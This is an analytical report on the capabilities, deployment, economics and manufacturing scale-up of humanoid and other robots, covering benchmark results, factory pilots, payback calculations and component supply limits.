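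Errors matter less when a robot can recover from them by itself. Figure, an American humanoid maker, filmed its robot handling packages on a conveyor for an hour and claimed 95% accuracy. The robot sometimes struggled but got going again by itself, so its errors slowed the work without requiring much human labour. For an employer, how long a robot works before it needs a person is therefore more useful to know than its accuracy. A robot can retry a missed towel but can't undo a broken glass or burnt food, which is one reason Rivière and Denain rate cooking so low.

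### Why navigation is ahead

Navigation requires less precision than grasping. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course and still arrive, but if its hand is ten centimetres off when it reaches for a glass, it misses the glass or knocks it over. Navigation also avoids most contact forces, whereas a hand has to press hard enough to hold an object without crushing it.

The same difference makes simulation more useful for navigation. Developers can model walls, floors and obstacles well enough for a robot to practise navigating in simulation. A grip is much harder to simulate, as Goldberg's glass of water illustrates.

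Failures are usually milder, too. Wheeled delivery robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road, which can be dangerous, but a remote operator can often move them. Even so, most of these robots stay within areas their operators have mapped, and people monitor some of them. Batteries also limit them. According to Rivière and Denain, the best four-legged robots run for about two hours and wheeled ones for 10 to 20.

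### Why transfer matters more than speed

Robots in the survey typically took 3 to 10 times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain argue that this is not the main obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day, though the longer hours only partly compensate. Twenty hours is two and a half times an eight-hour shift, so a robot that takes three times as long does about 83% of a worker's daily output, and one that takes ten times as long does 25%. A firm would need four of the slower robots to replace one worker, but it can work this out before buying and decide whether four cheap robots cost less than a salary. Speed matters even less at home, since few people mind if the laundry takes all afternoon while they are out.

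Poor transfer is harder to fix by buying more robots. If a robot can use only the locks it trained on, a second robot has the same limitation. Someone has to collect more data for each new lock, and for a single repetitive job a purpose-built machine will usually do better anyway. A warehouse can avoid the problem by keeping everything the same, but that isn't possible on a building site or in a home where someone buys new pans or moves the sofa.

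The survey found good evidence of transfer to unfamiliar settings for only two household tasks. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and its older π0.5, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied bedrooms it hadn't seen. But robots may cope more easily with new furniture than with a familiar object in an unfamiliar state, such as a dishwasher that is nearly full or a plate with dried food on it. Rivière and Denain found no tests of how robots handle such unfamiliar states.

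A slow robot is also unreliable at tasks where conditions keep changing while it works, such as handling items on a moving conveyor or cooking an omelette.

### How to read a robot demonstration

A video proves that a robot did something once. To learn more from it, the viewer needs to know what happened before, between and after the shots.

Video editing hides a robot's failures and its real speed. Some of the bedroom-tidying videos ran at up to ten times normal speed, and one company varied the playback speed so much that Rivière and Denain could only guess how fast its robot worked. An uncut hour of video such as Figure's is better evidence than a minute of highlights, even if the robot looks clumsier, because it shows the robot recovering from mistakes.

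Resets between attempts are easy to miss. A person may flatten a towel, put a key back in the same place on the table or remove an object the robot has dropped, so the robot starts every attempt from a familiar state. In a real job, each cycle starts where the last one ended, with any mistakes still in place. A film of several consecutive cycles with nobody touching the scene is therefore much stronger evidence of reliability than several separate successes.

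Human control of a robot can be completely or partly hidden. A plant-watering video from 1X, a humanoid maker, appeared to show a teleoperated robot. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts at campuses and offices, but acknowledged that many unusual situations required teleoperation. Robots doing paid work also still get remote help. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence says that the newer model means "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". Using remote help is a sensible way to run a robot, but the success rate alone doesn't show how much labour the team supplies.

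Even an honest success rate may come from too few attempts. A robot that succeeds 23 times out of 25 scores 92%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 75% to 98%. NVIDIA calculates that it takes 1,030 attempts to measure a rate of around 90% to within two percentage points. To support a claim of 99.9%, a robot would have to succeed about 3,000 times in a row. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) examined 13 recent papers that followed the field's usual practice. They typically used 10 to 20 attempts per condition, and none reported a margin of error.

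### Independent tests since the survey

PhAIL is also the name of Arkhangelskiy's own test, in which a real arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. He fine-tuned four publicly available models for the job and compared them with people who teleoperated the same arm. The best model took about seven times as long as the teleoperators, who would have been faster with their bare hands. Slides from an April event, *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), gave a lower speed, with the best model at 5% of human throughput and needing help about every four minutes, or 120 times in an eight-hour shift. The two speed figures differ partly because the paper caps the time counted for each operation at 240 seconds, which limits the penalty for failure. Picking and placing is the manipulation task on which robots have done best in commercial warehouses, so a general model with modest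 fine-tuning is clearly not yet a substitute for a system built for the job.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 18 harder tasks in July 2026, using real two-armed robots. Each model attempted each task ten times. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 attempts, or 12.8%. It stacked bowls 60% of the time but failed every attempt to plug in a charger or hang up mugs. Expert teleoperators succeeded in every attempt with the same arms, so the failures came from the software rather than the hardware.

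A parallel set of 42 simulated tasks helped to show what went wrong. When the researchers changed the lighting and background and added clutter, the leading model's score, which includes credit for partial progress, fell by 93%. On a key-insertion task, many models failed to line up the key or pass it to the other hand, but made the insertion movement anyway. They had learned the sequence of movements but not how to check whether each one had worked, so they couldn't recover when one failed.

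Success rates in simulation have since risen quickly. The best specialised robot model succeeded 8.8% of the time in early July and 19.3% by 10 September. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then tested GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, without training it for robots. Astra chose the positions of the robot's hands directly, and ordinary software turned these choices into joint movements. It averaged 22.5%, ahead of all 40 specialised models on the public leaderboard. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.9% with the same set-up. This is a marked change from the tests at Anthropic, where direct control by general models went badly.

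Astra's average covers very different results on individual tasks. It succeeded in 60% of attempts at arranging the largest number, where no specialised model reached 5%, but it never got tubes into a rack, which the best specialised model did 59% of the time. On precision tasks as a group, it scored 4%, against about 20% for the best specialised model. Astra also had an advantage, because the researchers gave only Astra a written description of each task and how it was scored. When they tried language models on real robots, unsafe movements damaged equipment. Within manipulation, digital AI seems to be improving fastest at understanding what to do, while contact and timing remain difficult.

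*X2Real* (2026), another simulated test from September, found a similar weakness in transfer. Its developers' unreleased model completed 53.9% of attempts under familiar conditions and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones. A second model, DreamZero, completed under 5% of tasks but got about a third of the way through them on average.

Robots' average success rate depends heavily on which tasks are counted. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports a figure from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, but the same robots would score zero if the only tasks were knitting sweaters and building shelves.

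Differences between the tests also explain much of the gap between Generalist's 99% and RoboDojo's 12.8%. Companies test their newest models on tasks they have prepared for. Independent testers mostly use older models that anyone can download, fine-tune them with less care than the developers would, and choose tasks that expose weaknesses. RoboDojo therefore probably understates what the best private models could do, but nobody outside the companies has shown by how much.

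### Which grades would change

These results give little reason to raise Epoch's grades. Inserting small objects still belongs under "significant limits in lab", because precision was among the weakest areas in independent tests and robots struggled to notice a misaligned part. Furniture assembly keeps the lowest grade, since none of the tests included a similar task.

The grade for tidying a bedroom is the least well supported. The task is rated "validated in lab" mainly because of Physical Intelligence's own demonstrations of π0.5. Chen and colleagues, who are outside the company, have since tested the model in RoboDojo. Its score fell by 72% when the simulated scene changed, and it failed most tasks on real robots. They had fine-tuned it on their own data and for different tasks, so their findings don't disprove the company's results in homes. But "significant limits in lab" is a reasonable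 grade until an independent group repeats the bedroom test.

Package handling could be rated higher. Rivière and Denain rated it only "validated in lab" because they knew of no real-world deployment, but Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, had already been sorting packages for customers for years. Epoch's task is harder than moving a parcel to the right bin, because it includes spreading out plastic mailers so a scanner can read the barcode. If the task were only sorting, it would deserve "production deployment".

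The grade for cooking still fits, but part of the reason for it is out of date. In February, nobody had tested whether a robot could learn a new recipe from a few examples. Since then, a robot running π0.7 has cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer with spoken coaching, and GEN-1.5 has learned short actions from a single demonstration. Neither has made a plate of pasta, but researchers have begun to test the kind of learning that Epoch's definition requires.

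## Where the new robots are at work and what slows their adoption

News reports make it hard to tell how many humanoid robots are worth their cost, because they tend to lump together robots that a company has announced, shipped, installed or put to productive work. An announced robot may exist only in a letter of intent. A shipped robot has left the factory, perhaps for a showroom. An installed robot is in a workplace, but engineers may still be testing it. A productive robot regularly does some of the customer's ordinary work, but may still cost more than it saves.

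### From announcement to daily work

The table places the main cases by the furthest stage they had reached by November 2026.

| Robots | Furthest stage | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's warehouse robots | Productive work | Over a million, mostly on wheels |
| Agility's Digit at GXO | Productive work | Three robots |
| Leju's Kuavo at ZhaoFeng | Productive work, for few hours | 12 to 15 robots |
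| Figure's robots at BMW Spartanburg | Installed for testing | Two robots in the 2025 pilot |
| AgiBot's humanoids | Shipped, some installed for testing | 15,000 built, eight in a factory trial |
| Tesla's Optimus | Early production | Line designed for a million a year |
| Apptronik's Apollo at GXO | Announced, after small trials | Up to 1,000 over four years |
| Humanoid's robots at Schaeffler | Announced | 1,000 to 2,000 by 2032 |

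BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, is the best-known case. After a first test of Figure's robots in 2024, BMW Group stated that none remained at the plant and that it had no timetable for bringing them back. Two robots then completed an 11-month pilot in 2025. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that they placed over 90,000 sheet-metal parts on a welding fixture in 1,250 hours, and that a conventional robot arm did the welding. That is about one part every 50 seconds. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that carmakers publish almost no human cycle times, so the figure is better evidence of the robots' endurance than of their speed.

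The logged hours also suggest that the robots were used less than the pilot's length implies. Two robots working ten-hour shifts every weekday for 11 months would have logged about 4,800 hours. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* mentions six months of daily runtime. Six months of ten-hour weekdays comes to 1,300 hours, so the logged total would be consistent with a single workstation running for about half the pilot.

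Figure's next model arrived in 2026 to collect parts from containers and load them onto trolleys. BMW Group (2026) wrote in June that Figure "demonstrates" the robots in this new use while development continues at the plant and at Figure, and Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* also calls it a first demonstration. BMW's logistics vice-president later told the New York Times that the robots were "still slower than humans", according to AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor*. Torka's *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany* describes a pilot that BMW has also announced in Leipzig. More than two years after the first test, BMW is still working out which tasks suit the robots.

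Agility Robotics, which makes the two-legged Digit, offers the clearest view of the business because it had to publish its accounts before going public. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reported sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025. Agility reported 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, read the same filing for a venture capital firm and found that $1.1 million of the sales came from parties with ties to the company, mainly an investor who bought five robots. All rental income fell within a line worth $213,349, enough to rent 25 robots for one month at today's rate. For the first half of 2026, Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) gives total revenue of $174,362 and no robot sales.

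The number of Digits at work is harder to establish. Agility's property and equipment, mostly deployed robots, had a book value of $15.9 million at the end of 2025. At $150,000 each, that would be about 100 robots, but the true number depends on what they cost to build and how far accountants have written them down. The customers that Nexithon Technologies lists account for fewer than 20. Agility's slides show three robots at the logistics company GXO and eight at the parts maker Schaeffler, although Schaeffler has mentioned only three. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary contracted for seven.

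The strongest case is GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, because GXO, the customer, confirms that Digit has moved over 100,000 totes (plastic carrying boxes) there since 2024, or roughly 200 per weekday over two years. In a trial at a Siemens plant in Germany, a robot from the British company Humanoid handled about 60 containers an hour for over eight hours, according to Banker's *Siemens и NVIDIA тестват хуманоиден робот, който работи 8 часа във фабрика* (2026). At that pace, one robot could move GXO's 200 daily totes in under four hours. GXO's chief executive has said that humanoids haven't yet earned the company a return, but he expects one in a couple of years.

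Most of the large numbers in the news are for robots that have yet to be built. Agility advertises over $300 million in orders, but they come from one three-year contract for 1,000 Digit 5 robots, and GeekWire found in the fine print that the total depends on Agility meeting milestones. DonanımHaber's *İlk kez bir insansı robot şirketi halka arz oldu* lists speed, uptime and accurate placement among the conditions. Agility has built about ten Digit 5s. GXO's plan for up to 1,000 robots from Apptronik is also conditional. Trials starting in 2027 must first meet agreed targets for productivity and safety, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

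Schaeffler plans to deploy 1,000 to 2,000 robots from Humanoid, starting at two German sites between December 2026 and June 2027. Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* reports that Schaeffler will also sell Humanoid at least a million actuators, the motor assemblies that move robots' joints. Even at 50 actuators per robot, 2,000 robots would need only 100,000. As a supplier, Schaeffler therefore has a reason to promote humanoids that an ordinary customer lacks.

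Tesla has begun "early production" of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, and plans to ship to customers in 2027. Elon Musk says the company has installed most of a line able to make a million robots a year, and that reaching this rate will take a year or longer (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

Chinese makers have shipped far more humanoids, but the use of these robots in factories is also small. AgiBot had built 15,000 by June 2026. That month, eight of them loaded and unloaded a tablet production line around the clock for six days, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). At ZhaoFeng, which makes wheel bearings, robots from Leju have been handling parts for a year with a success rate above 98%. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives their total as about 1,000 hours and 60,000 parts. This must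 be the total for the whole group, since it works out to one part a minute, which fits the known speed of a single robot. Each of the 12 to 15 robots worked only about 70 to 80 hours in the year, or two ordinary working weeks.

Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, 13 years after buying Kiva Systems, whose wheeled machines carry shelves to workers. Amazon built warehouses around these machines and gave them a job that doesn't require hands. In 2023 it began testing the humanoid robot Digit for moving empty totes, but there is no sign that humanoids do a noticeable share of its work.

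### Showrooms, laboratories and training centres

Alex Zhou, founder of the robotic-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand are really working. He thinks most of the others went to entertainment. HSBC analyst Helen Fang sees more industrial demand in China in 2026, with about half of humanoids going to factories, 30% to government and private programmes and 20% to exhibitions and demonstrations. Nexithon Technologies reports both estimates. Both can be roughly right, because they cover different years and a robot delivered to a factory isn't necessarily doing productive work there.

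Zhou's total is nearly three times the IFR's count of 7,000 full-size humanoids for the same year, probably in part because it includes smaller models. Universities and laboratories buy many of the smaller robots to test their own software. A robot that falls over can still be useful for their research, so these sales are weak evidence of how soon robots will replace warehouse workers.

Data collection is another reason to buy robots that can't yet pay for themselves. Shanghai opened a training centre for this purpose in January 2025, with room for over 100 humanoids. Factory pilots supply data too. Even when BMW had no Figure robots in its plant, it planned to work with Figure on capturing data. City News Service reports that recordings from the ZhaoFeng production line were irreplaceable because oil stains, changing light and people walking past made the workshop so different from a laboratory.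 A robot maker may therefore accept a loss on its first installations, but demand for robots to collect data could collapse if investors lose patience before the robots are useful enough for customers to buy them for their work.

### Integration and the redesign of work

To integrate a robot, engineers must fit it to the parts, the other machines and the timing of a production line. Agility charges $20,000 to $25,000 per robot for deployment, which is modest compared with a price of $200,000, but the customer must also do some of the work. At ZhaoFeng, the robots' hands couldn't hold parts steadily until the developers had run about 15,000 rounds of grasp training.

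Later copies of a robot workstation are much faster to set up. AgiBot's first took about four months to go live, and further ones took one to two weeks each. These are the company's own figures, and they describe copying one job rather than teaching a new one. A factory with 50 identical stations could spread the cost of the first setup across all of them, but a workshop that needs one robot would bear the whole cost. Simulation may shorten the process. Banker reports that virtual development cut the time needed for the Siemens robot from as much as two years to about seven months.

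Supporters of humanoid robots expect them to save money because they could in principle work in existing buildings without alterations. Most car plants have aisles, shelves and tools designed for people, and Centrum.cz notes that rebuilding a plant for conventional automation often costs more than the machines. So far, however, customers have had to adapt the work to the robot. BMW's 2025 pilot was limited to one task in a prepared and supervised area, while the people nearby switched between tasks and handled exceptions.

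An AgiBot executive told China Daily that finding commercially viable uses is now the main bottleneck, ahead of manufacturing capacity. The admission is more credible because AgiBot has an incentive to talk up demand.

### Repairs and battery life

A broken robot earns its owner nothing while it waits for parts, and nobody has run humanoids long enough to know how often they will break down. In the BMW pilot, the forearm failed more often than any other hardware because it packs motors, wiring and three directions of movement into a small, hot space. Figure redesigned it for the next model. City News Service reports that Leju's robots meet the required average time between failures but doesn't say what that time is.

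Agility assumes in its financial projections that a Digit lasts five years, or 36,500 hours at 20 hours a day. The entire fleet's 65,000 hours amount to less than two such lifetimes, spread over many robots. Even a Digit that had worked 20 hours a day for the past three years would have reached only 60% of its assumed lifetime. Sankar also noticed that Agility wrote $2.8 million off its equipment in 2025. He suspects that it retired older robots before they reached five years, though the filing doesn't specify which equipment lost value.

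Short battery life is easier to solve with money. The current Digit 4 works for two hours for every hour of charging, or at most 16 hours a day, so a customer needs three robots to keep two stations running around the clock. Agility Robotics promises in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* that the new model will work for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge. At that rate it could work nearly 22 hours a day and 11 robots could cover ten stations, so charging would add about 10% to the number of robots a customer needs instead of 50%.

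### The people who look after robots

One of BMW's three goals for its pilot was to limit how often a person had to intervene. Nexithon Technologies finds that no humanoid maker publishes the share of tasks that need a person, totes per robot per hour, or uptime. A buyer needs all three figures to work out whether a robot would pay for itself.

The cost of supervision relative to the labour a robot replaces depends on the robot's speed as well as its reliability. Suppose one worker at $30 an hour supervises ten robots, so supervision costs $3 per robot per hour. A robot that works at human speed replaces $30 of labour an hour, and supervision costs a tenth of that. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed replaces only $7.50, so the same $3 is 40% of the labour replaced. If each worker can supervise only four of these slower robots, supervision costs $7.50 per robot and the customer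 saves no labour.

### Robots that can fall over

A factory arm is bolted to the floor, so an emergency stop usually makes it safe. A two-legged humanoid keeps its balance by constantly adjusting its joints, so if an emergency stop cuts its power, it falls, possibly onto someone while holding a heavy box.

The international safety standard for humanoids, ISO 25785-1, is still in development, as is R15.108, a technical report for the United States and Canada on mobile robots that must balance actively. Agility's staff help to write both. Without an agreed standard, each buyer has to work out with safety experts what is acceptable at its own site. BMW brings safety experts in early at Spartanburg to settle matters such as clearances and spacing, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*.

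Customers can put the robot behind a barrier, but they then lose much of the advantage of a machine that fits into spaces built for people. Agility designed Digit 5 to work near people without a barrier. When it detects someone too close, it can move away, stop or sit down, and a separate safety controller oversees the response. Agility will have to show that this works day after day among tired and distracted workers. Wheeled robots avoid much of the balance problem, and the company Humanoid has an agreement with Schaeffler that covers actuators for them.

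### Six weeks or three and a half years

A firm usually judges a machine by its payback time, meaning how long the savings take to cover the purchase. For a robot that replaces paid labour, the payback time in days is

T = C / (h × s × w − m)

where C is the installed cost, h the hours it works each day, s its speed as a fraction of a person's, w the hourly cost of a worker and m the daily upkeep.

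If a $30,000 robot works around the clock at human speed and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it saves $720 a day and pays for itself in 42 days. A robot that costs $200,000 installed and works 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed does five hours' worth of human work a day. At the same wage it saves $150 a day, so it takes 1,333 days, or over three and a half years, to pay for itself. That is 32 times as long. The higher price accounts for a factor of 6.7, the slower speed for 4 and the shorter working hours for 1.2.

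Upkeep widens the gap, since Agility plans to charge buyers of Digit 5 about $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. The last column below adds this amount to each case, although a $30,000 robot might well cost less to maintain.

| Installed cost | Hours a day | Speed compared with a person | Payback without upkeep | Payback with upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 24 | 100% | 6 weeks | 7 weeks |
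| $30,000 | 20 | 25% | 7 months | 1.6 years |
| $200,000 | 24 | 100% | 9 months | 11 months |
| $200,000 | 20 | 50% | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| $200,000 | 20 | 25% | 3.7 years | 10.7 years |

A fast robot is a good investment even at $200,000. At that price, a slow one would wear out long before it paid for itself, if Agility's figure of a five-year working life is right. If the slow robot also needed a tenth of a supervisor's time, it would never pay for itself, because its savings would no longer cover its upkeep. Cheaper hardware helps, but once the price has fallen, speed, maintenance and supervision can matter as much.

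The robots at ZhaoFeng take 35 to 40 seconds for a job that a skilled worker does in 15, which is about 40% of human speed. A humanoid system costs 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns, or very roughly $100,000 to $230,000, according to a study by the consultancy NEXERY cited by Centrum.cz. NEXERY expects a price of about 1.3 million crowns by the end of the decade and payback in under a year where work is labour-intensive. According to Centrum.cz, nobody has yet publicly documented a payback on a factory line.

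Agility plans to charge about $8,500 a month to rent a Digit 5. Sankar puts the full cost of an American warehouse worker at $24 to $28 an hour, so to break even, the robot must do about 300 to 350 hours of human work a month, or about two shifts. At 20 hours a day it could work about 600 hours a month, so it would need to be at least half as fast as a person. In a warehouse that runs one shift, even a robot as fast as a person would cost nearly twice as much as the worker it replaced.

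DonanımHaber reports Agility's claim that renting a Digit could save a business around $100,000 a year. Since the rent is $102,000 a year, the robot would have to replace about $202,000 of labour annually. At Sankar's wages, it would have to match a worker's pace for 20 to 23 hours a day, every day of the year. That is possible in principle, but GXO's experience so far is very different.

### How fast firms adopted earlier automation

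Earlier machines also took a long time to spread after they became useful. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, though newer ones spread faster. Much of this delay comes from poor countries adopting technologies later than rich ones, so the average overstates how long a leading manufacturer would take.

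Factory electrification is a closer comparison. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors provided under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and took about two more decades to reach half. At first, owners mostly replaced a large steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to the machines. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the factory around the flow of work. Owners often put off this change until they built a new factory, because the old one still worked.

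Large firms usually adopt robots first. In *Automation and the Workforce*, Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022) analysed a US Census Bureau survey of over 300,000 firms. Only about 2% used robots, but those firms employed at least 12% of workers. A large firm can run a robot for more hours and spread the engineering costs over more stations. In *Robots and Firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) found a similar pattern among Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that were already performing better were more likely to adopt robots, and adopters increased output by 20 to 25% within four years. Gains of that size put pressure on competitors, yet many Spanish firms still had no robots in 2016.

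Humanoids could spread faster than earlier robots if they really needed no new buildings and little programming, and renting spares small firms the purchase price. City News Service argues that humanoids suit small and medium-sized factories that often change products, because conventional arms need too much adjustment each time. Although these factories have the most to gain from flexible robots, they may be the slowest to adopt them, because they have few engineers and few identical stations and often run a single shift.

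### Factories with little left for hands to do

Some experts doubt that large factories need many humanoids. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, warns that a humanoid can be a million-dollar solution to a hundred-dollar problem. DonanımHaber's *İnsanlar fabrikalarda halen ‘insansı robotlardan’ daha hızlı* explains that modern car plants have already automated most of their production lines, and that simpler machines can do many of the repetitive jobs that remain. If few tasks still depend on human hands, better robot hands will add little to output. The BMW pilot fits this view, because the humanoids only fed parts to an existing welding arm. Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief, accepts that hands are useful in a factory but questions the need for legs.

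This argument also supports optimistic long-run forecasts. If engineers can design factories that need almost no dexterity, an economy could automate much of its production before robots match human hands, as long as it builds new plants instead of waiting for robots that fit into old ones. Amazon's wheeled robots show how far this approach can go.

The argument is much less convincing for manufacturing as a whole. Even South Korea has nine manufacturing workers for every robot, and while many of them supervise, inspect or plan, others do work that needs hands. City News Service reports that humanoids aren't expected to take on wiring harnesses, the bundles of flexible cable that run through a car, for at least another eight years. The few remaining manual jobs can also hold up a whole production line, so their share of working time understates their importance. Many goods also come from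 small workshops that nobody designed around machines.

Renault will soon test whether the new robots add as little in plants like its own as Armstrong expects. It already runs 11,000 conventional robots and maintains that human skill and quick decisions remain irreplaceable, but it plans to go from ten of its headless Calvin robots at the end of 2026 to 350 a year later.

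## How fast robots can be manufactured

Robot makers can easily supply the 350 machines that Renault wants. But if robots became good enough for most factories, warehouses and building sites, orders would run into the millions, and makers would need new plants and far more parts to fill them. In their April 2026 study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate how long this would take. They assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that buyers and money are plentiful, and calculate how many machines the world could build.

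### Robot output in 2025

The table gives their estimates for five types of robot. The last column follows from the doubling times.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 9% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 22% |
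| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 29% |

If the humanoid trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Denain and Rivière doubt this, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million. Demand from showrooms and laboratories is also a poor guide to how many working robots firms would buy. Bethel, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* that 74% of the humanoids sold by Unitree, one of the two largest makers, go to universities, research institutions and individual developers, and only 9% go to industry.

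Even the starting figure for projections, the number of humanoid robots shipped in 2025, is uncertain. Omdia's estimate was about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), while IDC's was about 18,000, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). If shipments double every six months, this gap amounts to about three months of growth, so it would affect a forecast far less than an error in the doubling time would.

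The quadruped trend is more reliable. Output started from a larger base, and many buyers use the robots for inspection, security and surveillance.

### Tanks, rubber and artillery shells

Current trends can't show how quickly production would grow if demand suddenly jumped, so Denain and Rivière use past cases in which a war forced manufacturers to expand. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after each shock, where 2 means that output doubled.

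| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

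The estimate uses a typical speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, a range that covers every case except rubber and FPV drones. Multiplying each robot type's current growth rate by this speed-up gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones.

For humanoids, they assume that growth slows to one doubling every nine months, or a factor of 2.5 a year, by the end of 2027, when output would be about 200,000 a year. The speed-up raises that factor to between 3.5 and 5.5, which multiplies output by about 43 to 166 over three years. Output would then reach roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

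These cases could overstate or understate how fast robot production could grow. Governments at war ordered car makers to build tanks and planes, and no robot customer could force manufacturers to switch products. But a machine that replaces most manual labour would be worth far more to its buyers than artillery shells. Output also rose in every case, so the cases can't show how often a surge in demand fails to raise it. Synthetic rubber had the highest growth factor, but the industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with enormous government funding.

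The drone growth figure of 32% a year seems low given the wartime boom in FPV production. It may include hobby drones, which the war affected less.

### Building and staffing the factories

Tesla's factory in Shanghai produced its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. Denain and Rivière think a Chinese robot factory could take six to nine months if cost didn't matter, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes at least two years. Western firms can save time by refitting a car plant instead, which takes six to ten months in the United States. Ford converted a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

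One estimate of how much factory space robots need is based on Agility's plant, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. The estimate assumes the plant will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 people and running them another 40,000 to 120,000, which is not many for an industry of that size.

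The assumed output per square foot is a weak point because it comes from a target. Agility's plant currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, so its actual output per square foot is 12 to 40 times lower. Denain and Rivière's comparison with car factories, which make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year, is a better argument. If a humanoid is no harder to assemble than a car, their estimate is reasonable.

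Tesla's experience is some evidence that a humanoid may be harder to manufacture. In July 2026 the company was still installing its first lines for Optimus and gave investors no production figure. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) quotes Elon Musk calling the robot "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made".

### Why gearboxes set the limit

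A finished factory still needs parts. Denain and Rivière compared the world's yearly output of each major component with the number each robot needs. Most parts are plentiful. For example, manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

Reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, limit production the most. A reducer converts the fast, weak spin of a small electric motor into a slower, stronger one that can lift a heavy limb. The table shows the three main types. The number of strain-wave reducers per robot follows from the study's other figures.

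| Reducer | Typical joints | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

If humanoid makers got every planetary reducer in the world, the supply would limit them to 3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the output of 2025. If they got a quarter, the limit would be 125,000.

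Torque sensors and precise encoders (which measure the angle of a joint) come next, with enough of each for 1.25 million humanoids. Planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, would run out at 1.5 million, and servo motors at about 4.5 million.

None of these limits is permanent. Reducers must be precise to micrometres, not nanometres like computer chips, so their makers don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think a surge could increase it 10- to 30-fold.

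McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* differs from Epoch on which parts will be scarcest. It places strain-wave drives, roller screws and force sensors among the greatest risks, and treats cycloidal reducers as easier to scale. Epoch's ranking depends on how many parts factories make now, while McKinsey's also accounts for how hard it is to make more. Strain-wave drives need dedicated tools and measuring equipment, and new suppliers take a long time to qualify. If demand grew slowly, these obstacles would matter more than current output. McKinsey also points out that suppliers won't invest in large production lines while orders are small, and orders will stay small while robots are expensive.

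Better control software might ease the limits on robot production. Bethel and colleagues note that nobody has systematically measured how much play in the gears the software can tolerate before the robot's work suffers. If it can tolerate a lot, many more factories could make suitable reducers.

### The range for the end of 2030

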